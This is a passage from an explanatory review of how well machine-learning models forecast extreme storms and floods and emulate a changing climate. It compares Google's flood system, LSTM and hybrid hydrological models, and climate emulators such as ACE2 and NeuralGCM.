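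The starting weather also has to be possible. At its most intense, the altered trough was −22°C at the 500 hPa level. Weather balloons from Wallops Island, Virginia, have recorded nothing below −21°C at that date and hour since 1963. A single station can easily miss the coldest part of a trough, so the altered trough is near the edge of what happens in late September rather than beyond it. The method can't estimate how often such a trough meets a hurricane. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting temperatures, no forecast came close to the manufactured storm.

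They suggest training AI models on datasets with controlled numbers of these storms to find out whether the models learn from them. Researchers could test this with the existing FourCastNet experiment by adding artificial cyclones to the noTC data, retraining the model, and checking whether it can then forecast real Category 5 storms. The altered versions of Fiona wouldn't be suitable because they lack the intense core that is also missing from the noTC data. The storms would have to come from a physics-based model that resolves the core.

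## How well do learned models predict floods?

Flood forecasts come from a chain of models. A weather model forecasts the rain, a hydrological model turns the rain into river flow, and an inundation model turns the flow into a map of flooded land. An error in one model carries into the next, so if the weather model puts a storm over the wrong valley, even a perfect hydrological model will forecast a flood on the wrong river.

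The hydrological model works on a basin, the area of land that drains to a point on a river. Some of the rain that falls there evaporates, and the rest reaches the river hours or months later, depending on how long snow, soil and groundwater hold it back. The model can be wrong about any of these steps. The inundation model adds more errors, because on a flat floodplain a small mistake in the water level or the height of the ground can move the predicted edge of the flood a long way.

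Hydrologists usually score predicted flow by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1-\frac{\sum_t (Q_t-\hat Q_t)^2}{\sum_t (Q_t-\bar Q)^2}$$

Here $Q_t$ is the observed flow, $\hat Q_t$ is the predicted flow and $\bar Q$ is the average observed flow. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts $\bar Q$ scores 0.

Scores for Google's current global system give a rough idea of where the errors come from. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) reports a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0.83 for flow on the day of the forecast, at gauges where the network had trained on other years. Seven days ahead, it is 0.64. The hydrological model is the same, so most of the drop must come from the weather forecast. Leaving a basin's own flow records out of training typically lowers the score by 0.12 on the first day and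 0.10 on the seventh. By this measure, a week of weather uncertainty reduces accuracy more than a missing gauge does. But the scores cover daily average flow in all conditions, and most of those conditions are far from a flood.

### One network for thousands of rivers

Hydrologists traditionally calibrate a model for each basin, adjusting it until its flow matches the local gauge. This is impossible where there is no gauge. Learned models get around the problem by using one network for every basin:

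$$\hat Q_t = F_\theta(x_{t-364},\ldots,x_t;\,s)$$

The inputs are a year of daily weather, $x$, and a list of the basin's fixed characteristics, $s$. Google uses 92 characteristics, including slope, soil texture, forest cover and reservoir volume. The parameters $\theta$ are the same for every basin, so the network has to learn how the response to rain depends on $s$. It might learn that steep basins with clay soils flood within a day while flat, forested ones respond slowly. For an ungauged basin, developers take the characteristics from global maps, and the network predicts the flow from what it learned in similar basins.

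Researchers test learned flood models by withholding some river gauges from training and scoring the predictions there. The usual model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes weather data one day at a time and carries a memory forward, much as a basin stores water in its snow and soil. *Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that an LSTM trained on many basins beat the leading traditional models, even when the LSTM was tested outside its training sample and the traditional models were tested inside theirs.

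### Google's global system and its critics

Google applied the method worldwide. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's model with GloFAS, the global flood system of Europe's Copernicus programme. One LSTM processed the past year's weather and passed its internal state to a second, which processed the weather forecast. In basins without river gauges, the model's forecasts up to five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates, or better. The preprint, *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023), reports that the model was at least as accurate on five-year floods as existing forecasts were on one-year floods. A river reaches the level of a five-year flood about once in five years, so these floods are much less extreme than the gray swans of the previous section.

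Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, dispute these results. They argue that the evidence depended on subjective choices about accuracy, timeliness, the definition of an extreme and the benchmark. They think the system's real accuracy is probably much lower than reported, especially for extreme floods, with false positive and false negative rates above 90%. They warn that this could mislead people deciding whether to evacuate.

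Rates like these depend heavily on what counts as a correct forecast. The 2024 evaluation allowed a timing error of two days, so a forecast that put the peak a day late counted as a hit. With a limit of a few hours, the same forecast would count as both a miss and a false alarm. The critique is still serious, since a warning that comes a day late may be useless.

It also concerns the 2024 model, which Google has since replaced. The new version carries its memory continuously from past weather into the forecast, which removes a jump that sometimes appeared between the two. It also uses GraphCast's rain and temperature forecasts as inputs. Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* reports that the number of training gauges rose from 5,680 to nearly 16,000.

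Cohen and colleagues tested the new version at about 1,200 gauges over 2016–2023. In gauged basins, its forecasts six days ahead were not significantly worse than the old version's same-day estimates. In ungauged basins, the gain in lead time was only one day. The new design and the extra gauges didn't improve predictions in ungauged basins, but GraphCast did, raising the median NSE at seven days from 0.37 to 0.48. In a report at EGUsphere (2026), a referee cautions that some basins may have been classed as gauged for one version and ungauged for the other, which would make the comparison less reliable.

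These tests don't address Li and colleagues' point because they don't count the floods that the system caught or missed. GraphCast inputs improved the timing of rises and falls in the forecast flow but reduced its variability, which Cohen and colleagues link to smoothing from squared-error training. Counting floods matters because NSE, which is also based on squared error, can improve even as the forecast flood peaks get flatter.

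### Why an LSTM has a ceiling

An LSTM stores its memory in cells. For one cell, the daily update is

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the stored value and $g_t$ is new information from the day's weather. The three gates, $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$, are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much the cell keeps, adds and releases. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so $h_t$ can't leave that range either. The network then predicts flow as a weighted sum over its cells:

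$$\hat Q_t = b + \sum_k w_k h_{k,t} \;\le\; b + \sum_k |w_k|$$

Training fixes $b$ and the weights $w_k$. After that, no amount of rain can push the prediction above the limit on the right.

In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) calculated the highest flow that each of five LSTMs trained on Swiss basins could predict. This limit averaged 73 mm of water a day over the whole basin, or about 84 cubic metres per second for a basin of 100 km². The training data included a flood of 183 mm a day and 66 days above the limit, so the networks couldn't reproduce some of the floods they had trained on. Those days made up about 0.01% of the data, and missing them had little effect on the training score.

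Baste and colleagues then gave the networks more extreme rain. They replaced the rain on 201 heavy-rain dates in 25 basins with the amounts expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years, which engineers use to design infrastructure. They compared the LSTMs with a hybrid that combines a neural network and a conventional hydrological model. In the three basins with the most runoff, going from the 50-year to the 300-year one-day storm increased the rain by 39%. The hybrid's predicted peak flow rose by 51% and the LSTMs' by only 6%. Hydrologists expect flow to rise faster than rain in such storms, because more of the ground becomes saturated.

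The LSTMs never predicted more than 60 mm of flow a day, even with an unrealistic 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days. The tanh limit can't fully explain this, because many cells were still well short of it in the one-day storms. The gates also contributed, often keeping the extra rain out of the memory altogether.

| Model | Limit set by the weights (mm/day) | Highest flow produced (mm/day) | Largest flood in training (mm/day) |
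|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 64 cells, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 cells, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| LSTM, 256 cells, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |
| Hybrid, Swiss data | None | 144 | 183 |

More cells and more varied training data raise the ceiling but don't remove it. Google's network has 512 cells in each of its two layers and was trained on far more varied data, so its ceiling is probably higher than any of these. Giving high flows more weight in training improves predictions of peaks but somewhat reduces overall accuracy. Developers could also replace the bounded functions with unbounded ones, but this tends to make training unstable.

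The design storms never happened, so no measured flow can show which model was right. With the real rain on the same 201 dates, the LSTMs' errors were slightly smaller than the hybrid's. The ceiling matters only for the very largest floods.

### Hybrids that conserve water

The hybrid's conventional part keeps an account of the basin's water:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + P_t - E_t - Q_t$$

$S$ is the water stored in snow, soil and the ground, $P$ is precipitation, $E$ is evaporation and $Q$ is the flow out. The neural network sets the parameters, such as how much water the soil can hold. An LSTM's gates can in effect discard some of the rain, but here all of it must be stored, evaporate or flow out, and once the soil is full, more of it runs off.

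Several groups have tested extrapolation on real floods by withholding the largest ones from training. Baste and colleagues summarise three of these studies, in which the models performed more similarly than the design storms would suggest. In the first, an LSTM beat one conventional model on the most extreme floods and was slightly worse than another. A hybrid was slightly better than an LSTM in the second study and clearly better in the third. An LSTM modified to conserve mass gained little, so the other structure in a hybrid must matter too. *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020) reported that a plain LSTM extrapolated well to Hurricane Harvey, given suitable training and a good choice of rain gauges.

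A hybrid model did best in the largest recent test. Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*. It calculates hourly flow in more than 800,000 stretches of US river. At 2,831 gauges over 2009–2018, its median NSE was 0.68, compared with 0.46 for the US government's physics-based National Water Model and 0.36 for an operational system based on LSTMs. For floods of at least the 50-year size, the hybrid predicted the peak's size to within 20% and its timing to within three hours in 33% more cases than the National Water Model.

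On 492 mostly smaller basins, a stronger research LSTM had a slightly higher NSE than the hybrid, 0.73 against 0.71. But in floods larger than the 100-year flood, the LSTM's typical error in the peak was 59%, and the hybrid's was about a third lower. Some of that gap may come from the different rainfall datasets the two models used. Both models also used rain estimated after the event, so the results show how well they simulate floods when the rain is roughly known, which is easier than forecasting them.

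Comparing hybrid models with each other avoids the problem of different rainfall. Yang and colleagues added faster runoff to a hybrid model, including runoff from rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it. The overall scores hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at NSE would have seen no reason to include it, but errors in the peak fell for floods of every size.

If a dataset consistently gives a mountain basin too little rain, an LSTM can learn to compensate, but a hybrid can't because it must conserve water. In the ordinary Swiss test, the LSTMs did better overall, with a median NSE of 0.84 against 0.79. In four basins, the hybrid got the timing right but its predictions drifted steadily away from the observed flow, which Baste and colleagues attribute to this kind of imbalance between rainfall and flow.

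### Why rain is the weak link

Suppose a thunderstorm drops 100 mm of rain on 25 km² of land, and the soil can absorb 20 mm. The other 80 mm runs off, and a small river floods. A weather model with a 25 km grid predicts the correct total volume of rain but spreads it over 625 km², at a depth of 4 mm. In the hydrological model, the soil absorbs all of it, so the forecast shows no flood.

GraphCast had a similar problem in South Korea. Breeze in Busan's *What an Accurate Rainfall Forecast Can Still Miss* (2026) describes a September study in which Hong and colleagues examined ten very wet days in the summer of 2020 using 549 rain gauges. GraphCast matched the overall pattern of rain better than a regional physics-based model at a similar resolution (a correlation of 0.54 against 0.46), but it missed 24-hour peaks of more than 100 mm on eight of the ten days.

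Coarse resolution was only part of the reason. Gauges in a mountainous area recorded about 20 mm more rain than gauges in a comparison area. GraphCast predicted a difference of 8 mm and the physics-based model 14 mm, although both carried nearly the same amount of moisture towards the country. In GraphCast, air rose too weakly over the mountains, which fits the weak vertical motion that Bonavita found in Pangu-Weather. These results cover only ten selected days, and the physics-based figure averages 27 versions of the model, while GraphCast ran once. The problem also doesn't affect every storm equally. GraphCast predicted most of Dubai's record rain, averaged over a 100 km box, five days ahead.

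Training on reanalysis rain can also introduce errors. Google's archive of HRES forecasts begins around 2012 and its GraphCast archive around 2016, so for earlier years Google substitutes rain from ERA5-Land, a reanalysis of conditions at the land surface. Cohen and colleagues assume that the reanalysis and forecast rain have similar statistics. If the statistics differ, the network may learn to correct a bias in the reanalysis and then apply that correction to live forecasts that don't have the bias.

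Foundation models also predict intense rain poorly. For *ExEBench*, a benchmark of extreme events, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Aurora to predict satellite-measured rain on a 0.1-degree grid. At 30 minutes ahead, it detected 65% of rain above 10 mm an hour and 32% of rain above 30 mm an hour. With a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters, it detected 41% and 5% at 30 minutes, and 8% and almost none at three hours. The benchmark has no specialised rain-forecasting model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether another model would have done better.

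Flash floods are harder to predict because they develop within hours of the rain. In July 2025, heavy overnight rain in Texas raised the Guadalupe River from low flow to a destructive peak within hours, along a branch that had no gauge. A model of daily average flow, such as Google's river model, can't represent a peak like that. On sharp peaks, the hourly version of Yang and colleagues' hybrid model had errors 36–42% smaller than the daily version. But its timing was typically off by 4.5–6 hours across the US, which could use up all the warning time on a small, steep river.

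Gauch (2026), in *AI for Global Hydrologic Modeling & Inundation Mapping*, explains that Google handles flash floods separately from river floods. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* says that flash flood warnings are hard to extend worldwide because local systems need expensive sensors and calibration at each site, and wider systems depend on radar and detailed drainage maps.

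### Rivers without gauges

Forecasts are less accurate in countries with few river gauges, and nobody can measure by how much. Google Research has added close to 250,000 forecast points in 150 countries for expert users, including "virtual gauges" whose forecasts it could not verify. Yang and colleagues face the same difficulty within the US, where their model covers hundreds of thousands of river stretches that have no gauge. They say this capability still needs testing on withheld gauges.

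Tests on withheld gauges probably overestimate accuracy in the places that most need predictions, because the withheld gauges are in countries that measure their rivers and are often near gauges in the training data. Dry regions are a particular concern, since Yang and colleagues found that median NSE fell from 0.73 in humid basins to 0.34 in the driest. Google's system is also weaker in dry basins, where flow depends closely on individual storms and there is little soil water or snow to smooth it out.

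Local records help even if Google doesn't have them. Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience* announces the code release for both versions of the model, so that a flood agency can train or fine-tune it on its own river records.

### What foundation models add

Yu and colleagues expect foundation models to help most where data are scarce, by applying what they learned elsewhere. River models already do this on a small scale. *Fine Flood Forecasts* (2025) used the foundation-model approach, pre-training one LSTM on 6,375 basins so that it could be fine-tuned with local data. But the network has only 260,000 parameters, while Aurora has about 5,000 times as many.

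Larger foundation models have a more obvious role in mapping floods from satellite images. These maps show floods that have already happened, so making them is a different task from forecasting, but they help rescuers and can be used to check inundation models. In ExEBench, Zhao and colleagues used each network to mark flooded open land and flooded urban areas from radar images taken before and during a flood. They trained on 405 images and tested on 285 from floods in Houston and Lumberton. The table gives each network's F1 score out of 100 after all its parameters were fine-tuned, followed in brackets by the score for the same network trained from random values.

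| Network | Parameters | Pre-training data | Open land | Urban areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 7 million | Brain scans | 72.8 (74.5) | 10.7 (0.0) |
| SegFormer | 4 million | Everyday photographs | 71.5 (71.4) | 12.9 (4.6) |
| ConvNeXt | 60 million | Everyday photographs | 73.7 (71.3) | 16.9 (13.9) |
| Prithvi | 129 million | Satellite images | 33.1 (37.5) | 1.5 (2.7) |
| Prithvi-2 | 353 million | Satellite images | 53.7 (53.7) | 5.8 (7.3) |
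| DOFA | 152 million | Satellite images, including radar | 20.6 (19.1) | 2.1 (2.3) |

The small general-purpose image networks clearly outperformed the satellite foundation models, and pre-training on satellite images made little difference. This is partly because Prithvi and Prithvi-2 were not pre-trained on radar images. DOFA was, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it does not account for some properties of radar signals that distinguish flooded ground, and in one image it marked a permanent river as a flood. The networks were also trained with different settings, so the ranking may partly reflect how well those settings suited each one.

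Pre-training helped Prithvi-2 more when the images resembled the optical images in its pre-training data. In mapping burned land from such images, it scored 90.0, compared with 87.9 when it started from random values. It was also the best network when Zhao and colleagues froze its pre-trained part and trained only a small decoder, which saves a lot of computation. But with full fine-tuning, SegFormer scored 89.6 with about a ninetieth of Prithvi-2's parameters.

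None of the networks could map urban floods reliably. Radar reflections from buildings are easily confused with those from water, and flooded streets made up a tiny share of the training images. The best score was 16.9, which is too low for rescuers to use the maps to decide which streets to search.

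## Can a learned model simulate decades of a changing climate?

A 40-year simulation in six-hour steps takes more than 58,000 passes through a network, compared with 40 for a ten-day forecast, so an error too small to notice in the forecast can ruin the simulation. Suppose a network makes the air 0.001°C too warm at every step and multiplies any error it receives by $a$. The total error then follows

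$$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + 0.001$$

If $a$ is 0.99, the network removes 1% of the old error at each step, and the total levels off at 0.1°C. If $a$ is 1, nothing removes the error, and the model drifts by about 1.5°C a year. If $a$ is 1.001, the error passes 1,000°C within five years. After ten days, the three errors are still within 0.01°C of each other, so the models would have nearly the same forecast scores.

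Real networks make many errors that interact. One likely source of these errors is the lack of fine detail in the training data, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues also blame for the missing butterfly effect. Beucler and colleagues note that many AI weather models drift away from a realistic climate or become unstable after several months.

To simulate a changing climate, a learned model needs the right forced response as well as stability. A model that repeated one average year forever would be perfectly stable, and one that shuffled the real weather of the 1990s would also have realistic variability, but neither could predict what happens when carbon dioxide doubles.

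### How ACE2 and NeuralGCM take a step

ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a climate emulator that replaces the whole atmospheric model with a neural network. It has 450 million parameters and a grid of one degree, or about 110 kilometres (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, *ACE2*, 2024). The network receives the temperature, humidity and wind in eight layers of air, and conditions near the surface. The user supplies sea temperatures, sea ice, incoming sunlight and the global carbon dioxide concentration. The network predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, and the program then replaces the predicted sea temperatures with the user's.

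After each step, the program also corrects the output so that the atmosphere can't gain or lose dry air. It does this by adjusting surface pressure by the same amount everywhere. The first version of ACE had no such correction, and its average surface pressure drifted. For water, the program enforces

$$\frac{\langle \Delta W\rangle}{\Delta t} = \langle E\rangle - \langle P\rangle$$

Here $W$ is the water in the air, $E$ is evaporation, $P$ is precipitation and the brackets denote global averages. If evaporation is 3.0 mm a day and the water in the air grows by 0.1 mm a day, precipitation must average 2.9 mm a day. If the network predicts 3.2 mm, the program multiplies precipitation everywhere by 2.9/3.2. ACE2 has no equivalent correction for energy.

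NeuralGCM keeps more of a conventional model than ACE2 does. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes a solver that calculates the large-scale flow from physical equations and a neural network that supplies the effects of clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale motion. The network works on one vertical column of air at a time, with the same parameters for every column. It typically updates its contribution every 30 simulated minutes, while the solver takes several shorter steps in between. Kochkov and colleagues trained the network and solver together on forecasts that they gradually lengthened from six hours to five days, whereas ACE2's training forecasts covered only 12 hours.

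NeuralGCM also takes its sea temperatures from the user. This makes the task much easier, because air over the sea stays close to the temperature of the water. A simulation of 1980–2020 that warms by the right amount gets much of that warming from its input. To simulate future decades, the user first needs a prediction of sea temperatures.

ACE2 ran for 1,000 years without drifting when given sea temperatures that repeated the same seasonal cycle. Watt-Meyer and colleagues report that about a third of NeuralGCM's early simulations became unstable before reaching 30 years. Another group has since tested a version of NeuralGCM that holds average surface pressure fixed, and it completed all 37 runs from 1980 to 2023.

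Stable models can still differ in quality. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained four copies of ACE2 on the same physics-based simulations, each starting from different random parameters, and one tracked the historical climate much worse than the others. The short-range training error doesn't reliably identify the best copy, so they ran eight five-year simulations after every pass through the training data and kept the version with the smallest long-term errors.

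### Fast waves and slow winds

A simulation that started decades ago can't be expected to match the weather on a particular date, so researchers compare its statistics with those of the real atmosphere. In *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator*, Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues (2025) ran ACE2 and NeuralGCM 37 times each from different dates in 1980. Both models reproduced two processes that take days to weeks: the large waves that organise tropical rain, and the way storms outside the tropics exchange momentum with the jet stream.

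ACE2 and NeuralGCM had trouble with slower atmospheric cycles. In the quasi-biennial oscillation, winds high above the equator switch between easterly and westerly over a cycle of about 28 months. In ACE2, these winds varied by roughly the right amount but had no regular cycle. NeuralGCM's runs tended to settle into lasting easterlies or westerlies, and two runs flipped abruptly after 30 years or more. Neither model captured the timing of a roughly 150-day cycle in which the Southern Hemisphere's belt of westerly winds shifts towards the pole.

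Baxter and colleagues suspect that the training is the cause. The 28-month cycle advances by only about 1/3,400 of its length in six hours, so a network that ignores it loses almost no accuracy. The models also represent the upper atmosphere poorly. For example, ACE2 treats everything above about 20 km as a single layer.

Physics-based models often fail this test too. Baxter and colleagues show two examples, one of which had a six-month cycle. Extra vertical levels and careful tuning of the waves that drive the winds helped the other get the period right, but its winds varied too little. The failure of ACE2 and NeuralGCM is therefore a good reason not to use them to study this cycle, but it does little to justify preferring physics-based models in general.

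### What an emulator inherits, and what it loses

When an emulator produces too many hot days, the error may come from the emulator itself or from its "parent", the model or reanalysis that supplied its training data. Gan Zhang (2026) separated these two sources of error in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* by testing three versions of ACE2, one trained on ERA5 and two on SHiELD, a physics-based atmospheric model from the US agency NOAA.

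SHiELD exaggerates summer heat. The threshold for its hottest 1% of summer days, measured as a departure from normal, is 13% higher than ERA5's. The threshold is 9–10% higher in the two emulators trained on SHiELD and less than 2% higher in the one trained on ERA5. In 2001–2010, SHiELD also had 1.2 to 3.2 times as many days as ERA5 above fixed temperature limits ranging from 25 to 35°C. The original SHiELD-trained ACE2 reproduced this excess, even though it wasn't trained on those years. Anyone using it to count dangerously hot days would first have to correct for SHiELD's bias.

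The emulators did not inherit the land's memory. Soil stores rain, so wet ground can cool the air by evaporation for weeks, while dry ground lets it heat up. ACE2 has no variable for soil moisture. Zhang measured the effect with the autocorrelation of daily temperature,

$$r(k) = \mathrm{corr}(T_t,\,T_{t+k})$$

where $T_t$ is the departure from normal on day $t$. If hot days tell you nothing about the temperature $k$ days later, $r(k)$ is zero. In summer, it fell below 0.1 within 8 days in the emulators, compared with 12 days in SHiELD and 11 in ERA5. Over northern land outside the tropics, the emulators kept only 28–55% of their parents' summer memory at 20–30 days. Their large-scale pressure patterns persisted about as long as in the parents, which suggests that the loss comes from the land.

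NeuralGCM has no soil moisture either, but it seems to keep its summer temperature memory. On one measure, its memory was 97% of ERA5's, compared with 54% for the ERA5-trained ACE2. NeuralGCM's advantage is uncertain because it was not statistically significant over northern land alone or when Zhang defined normal temperatures differently.

The results for rain are clearer. Zhang correlated evaporation with rainfall two to four weeks earlier and found that the summer correlation in all four models was only about a fifth of that in their parents. Controlling for soil moisture removed more than 90% of the correlation in the parents. NeuralGCM's persistent temperatures must therefore have another source, perhaps the lower atmosphere.

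The emulator's lack of soil moisture may matter little for a heatwave of a few days. These heatwaves depend heavily on the pressure pattern, and in the emulator Zhang checked, the patterns during severe heat resembled SHiELD's. Zhang also cites a study in which two AI models reproduced the observed frequency of heatwaves. Soil moisture is likely to matter more after a drought, because once the soil dries out, energy that would have evaporated water heats the air instead. An emulator without soil moisture can't represent how a dry spring makes July hotter, so it could produce the right number of heatwaves overall but too few in drought years. Zhang considers this likely and worth investigating, but didn't measure it.

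### Eight models in a warmer world

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) gave eight AI models the same test. Developers trained the models on ERA5 data for 1979–2014, with one partial exception, then used them to simulate the atmosphere through 2024 given observed sea temperatures. The rules banned carbon dioxide as an input because its concentration rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and memorise when particular El Niños occurred.

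Most of the models had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, an established physics-based model. The comparison favours the learned models because they were trained on the same dataset that Henn and colleagues used to measure the errors. They also reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño. But most were too cold in 2015–2024, the years after the training period, and several warmed too slowly.

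The hardest test raised sea temperatures everywhere by 2 or 4°C. Nobody has observed such a world, so Henn and colleagues compared the results with those of the climate model GFDL-CM4, in which the land warms more than the sea, as physical theory predicts.

| Model | Recent warming, 2015–2024 | Response to seas 4°C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (1° version) | Close to ERA5 | Land warms more than sea |
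| DLESyM | Close to ERA5 | Land warms more than sea |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Close to ERA5 | General warming, no extra over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Too weak | Sea air warms too little, land cools |
| cBottle-1.3 | Too weak | Sea air warms too little, land cools |
| MD-1.5 | Too weak | Sea air warms too little, land cools |

Cooler continents beside much warmer oceans are implausible. The cause may be how developers fill in the sea temperature map over land, where there are no values. cBottle and MD-1.5 use a constant, which doesn't rise when the seas warm. However, the ArchesWeather models also use a constant and didn't cool the land, while ACE2.1 needs no fill values and did cool it. DLESyM extends sea temperatures across the land and warms those values too, so its good result may be partly due to its input. NeuralGCM's result is the most convincing, probably because its equations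 for air flow still hold in a warmer world.

Henn, who reported ACE2.1's failure, works at the institute that develops ACE. The model probably simulates too little historical warming because it was not allowed to use carbon dioxide as an input. The original ACE2 had that input and followed the warming trend well.

### Telling warm seas from carbon dioxide

The original ACE2 followed the trend partly for the wrong reason. When Watt-Meyer and colleagues let the seas warm as observed but held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level, the SHiELD-trained version lost much of its near-surface warming. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, this time with a matching SHiELD simulation for comparison. The emulator warmed by about 0.3°C between 1980 and 2020, far less than SHiELD.

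A simple equation shows what went wrong. Suppose the air temperature depends on sea temperature $S$ and carbon dioxide $C$:

$$\Delta T = a\,\Delta S + b\,\Delta C$$

If the two always rise together in the training data, so that $\Delta C = k\,\Delta S$, then $\Delta T = (a+bk)\,\Delta S$. The data determine the sum $a+bk$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately, so a network can give carbon dioxide far too much weight and still match the whole historical record. Neighbouring humidity readings cause the same ambiguity in attribution maps.

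Training on more climates doesn't help an emulator separate the effects of carbon dioxide and ocean temperature if the two still change together. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) joined ACE2 to a slab ocean, a single layer of water that warms and cools with the air above it. The emulator was trained on SHiELD climates that had settled at one, two and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide, and it reproduced a climate at three times that level, which was not in its training data. But when its developers quadrupled carbon dioxide all at once, the lower atmosphere reached its final temperature within about 90 days. The ocean could not have warmed enough to support that temperature so soon, so the extra heat had no physical source.

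The simulation conserved water exactly but was still badly wrong. Its rainfall dropped by almost 1 mm a day, about ten times the drop in SHiELD. Clark and colleagues trace most of this to the water correction. Water vapour in the air surged and evaporation didn't keep up, so the program cut rainfall to balance the water budget.

Their remedy was to break the link in the training data. They ran nine five-year SHiELD simulations in which the seas warmed by 1°C a year while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a new value:

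$$X = 2^{n}X_0$$

Here $n$ is a random number between −2 and 2, and $X_0$ is one, two or four times the recent concentration. The resulting concentrations range from a quarter of the recent level to 16 times that level, in combinations that would never occur in nature. Clark and colleagues mixed these runs with ordinary simulations to train a new emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+. Training it took 90 simulated years, about a quarter fewer than either earlier emulator.

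With seas 4°C warmer, the new emulator's temperature response differed from SHiELD's by only 0.22°C (RMSE), and the land no longer cooled. After a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, its atmosphere changed at the same pace as SHiELD's. Clark and colleagues also trained versions without the random carbon dioxide runs, and these did worse on both tests. A new energy-conservation constraint helped those versions somewhat, but less than the random runs did, and it made little difference once those runs were included.

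The new emulator is still not always stable. Clark and colleagues ran it for 1,000 years in each of four climates, and three runs were stable. In year 506 of the fourth, the winds in the stratosphere fluctuated, and almost all the water there disappeared within a year. The air near the surface then warmed by 1.6°C over about eight years, although the external forcing had not changed. The cause is unknown. The older ACE2-SOM, which has a worse forced response, had completed all four runs.

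### An ocean from 6,000 years ago

A slab ocean has no currents and no deep water to take up heat, so climate projections need a more complete ocean model. SamudrACE joins ACE2 to a learned model of the full-depth ocean and can simulate centuries. Beucler and colleagues report that its El Niños have about the right strength but recur too regularly, roughly every three years. SamudrACE's developers trained it on 200 years of a simulated pre-industrial climate and have not yet shown that it can simulate a changing climate.

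Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, gave an ocean emulator a gentler test than global warming. They trained it on about 290 years of pre-industrial climate from the physics-based model CESM2, then supplied the surface heating and winds from CESM2's simulation of 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was different and this changed the seasons. At most 0.01% of the ocean temperatures and salinities in any region fell outside the range of the training data, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation of doubled carbon dioxide. Unfamiliar values are therefore unlikely to explain any errors the emulator makes in this test.

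The emulator reproduced the broad pattern of change in the upper ocean but underestimated the size of the changes. Simple models that converted surface conditions directly into ocean temperatures also recovered much of the pattern near the surface. Unlike these models, the emulator also captured changes in the seasonal cycle and in the ocean's variability, so it had learned something about how the ocean moves. It failed to reproduce the slow changes in the deep ocean.

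Subel and Zanna also compared copies of the emulator saved at different stages of training. A copy that had settled on small average errors in the pre-industrial climate didn't necessarily respond well to the older climate. During training, they had given extra weight to slowly changing parts of the ocean, which would otherwise contribute little to the squared error. This reduced the average bias but had little effect on the response. A developer who picked the copy with the lowest error could therefore have the wrong one for studying a changed climate. Five-year test runs like those for ACE2 wouldn't fully solve this, because they measure average errors in climates like those of the training data.

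### Learning from one Earth or many simulated ones

Developers disagree about what data to use to train emulators for climate projections. Observations describe the real Earth, but they cover only one episode of modern warming, in which greenhouse gases, aerosols and sea temperatures changed together. Beucler and colleagues, several of whom build ACE or its hybrid competitors, argue that a credible model must let users change each driver separately and must pass tests outside the historical record. The AIMIP results support them, since some models predicted that warmer seas would warm the land and others that they would cool it, even though the models had similar errors in the recent climate.

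NeuralGCM is the best counterexample. It was trained on ERA5 and still responded plausibly to warmer seas. Its training data ended in 2017, but Kochkov and colleagues found no clear rise in its weather forecast errors through 2022, while GraphCast's errors grew. However, much of NeuralGCM's physics came from equations rather than observations, and the version that Zhang ran warmed only a third as fast as ERA5. It also has no carbon dioxide input, so a user can't use it to test the effect of doubling the concentration.

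Developers can simulate as many climates as their computing resources allow, including impossible ones, and check an emulator against each simulation. But the simulations come from the parent model, so the emulator can reproduce that model's errors. An emulator of SHiELD inherits its excess of hot days, and a perfect emulator would also inherit its climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Climate sensitivity differs between physics-based models, and training an emulator on each of them would reproduce the differences without showing which model is right.

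Simulations are still the better starting point for projections, provided that users treat the emulator as a fast copy of the climate model that produced them. Users can study more scenarios and rare events with the emulator than with the original model, but its results provide no new evidence about how much the Earth will warm.

The hybrid model CliMA tries to combine simulations and observations. Its developers keep the equations for air flow and radiation, train the parts that represent small-scale processes on detailed simulations, and then adjust those parts to match long-term satellite statistics instead of the next day's weather. They rely most on observations where the conditions expected in a warmer climate already occur somewhere on Earth. Snow is one example, because a cold mountain may come to resemble a milder mountain today as the climate warms. Translocation in weather forecasting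 uses the same idea.

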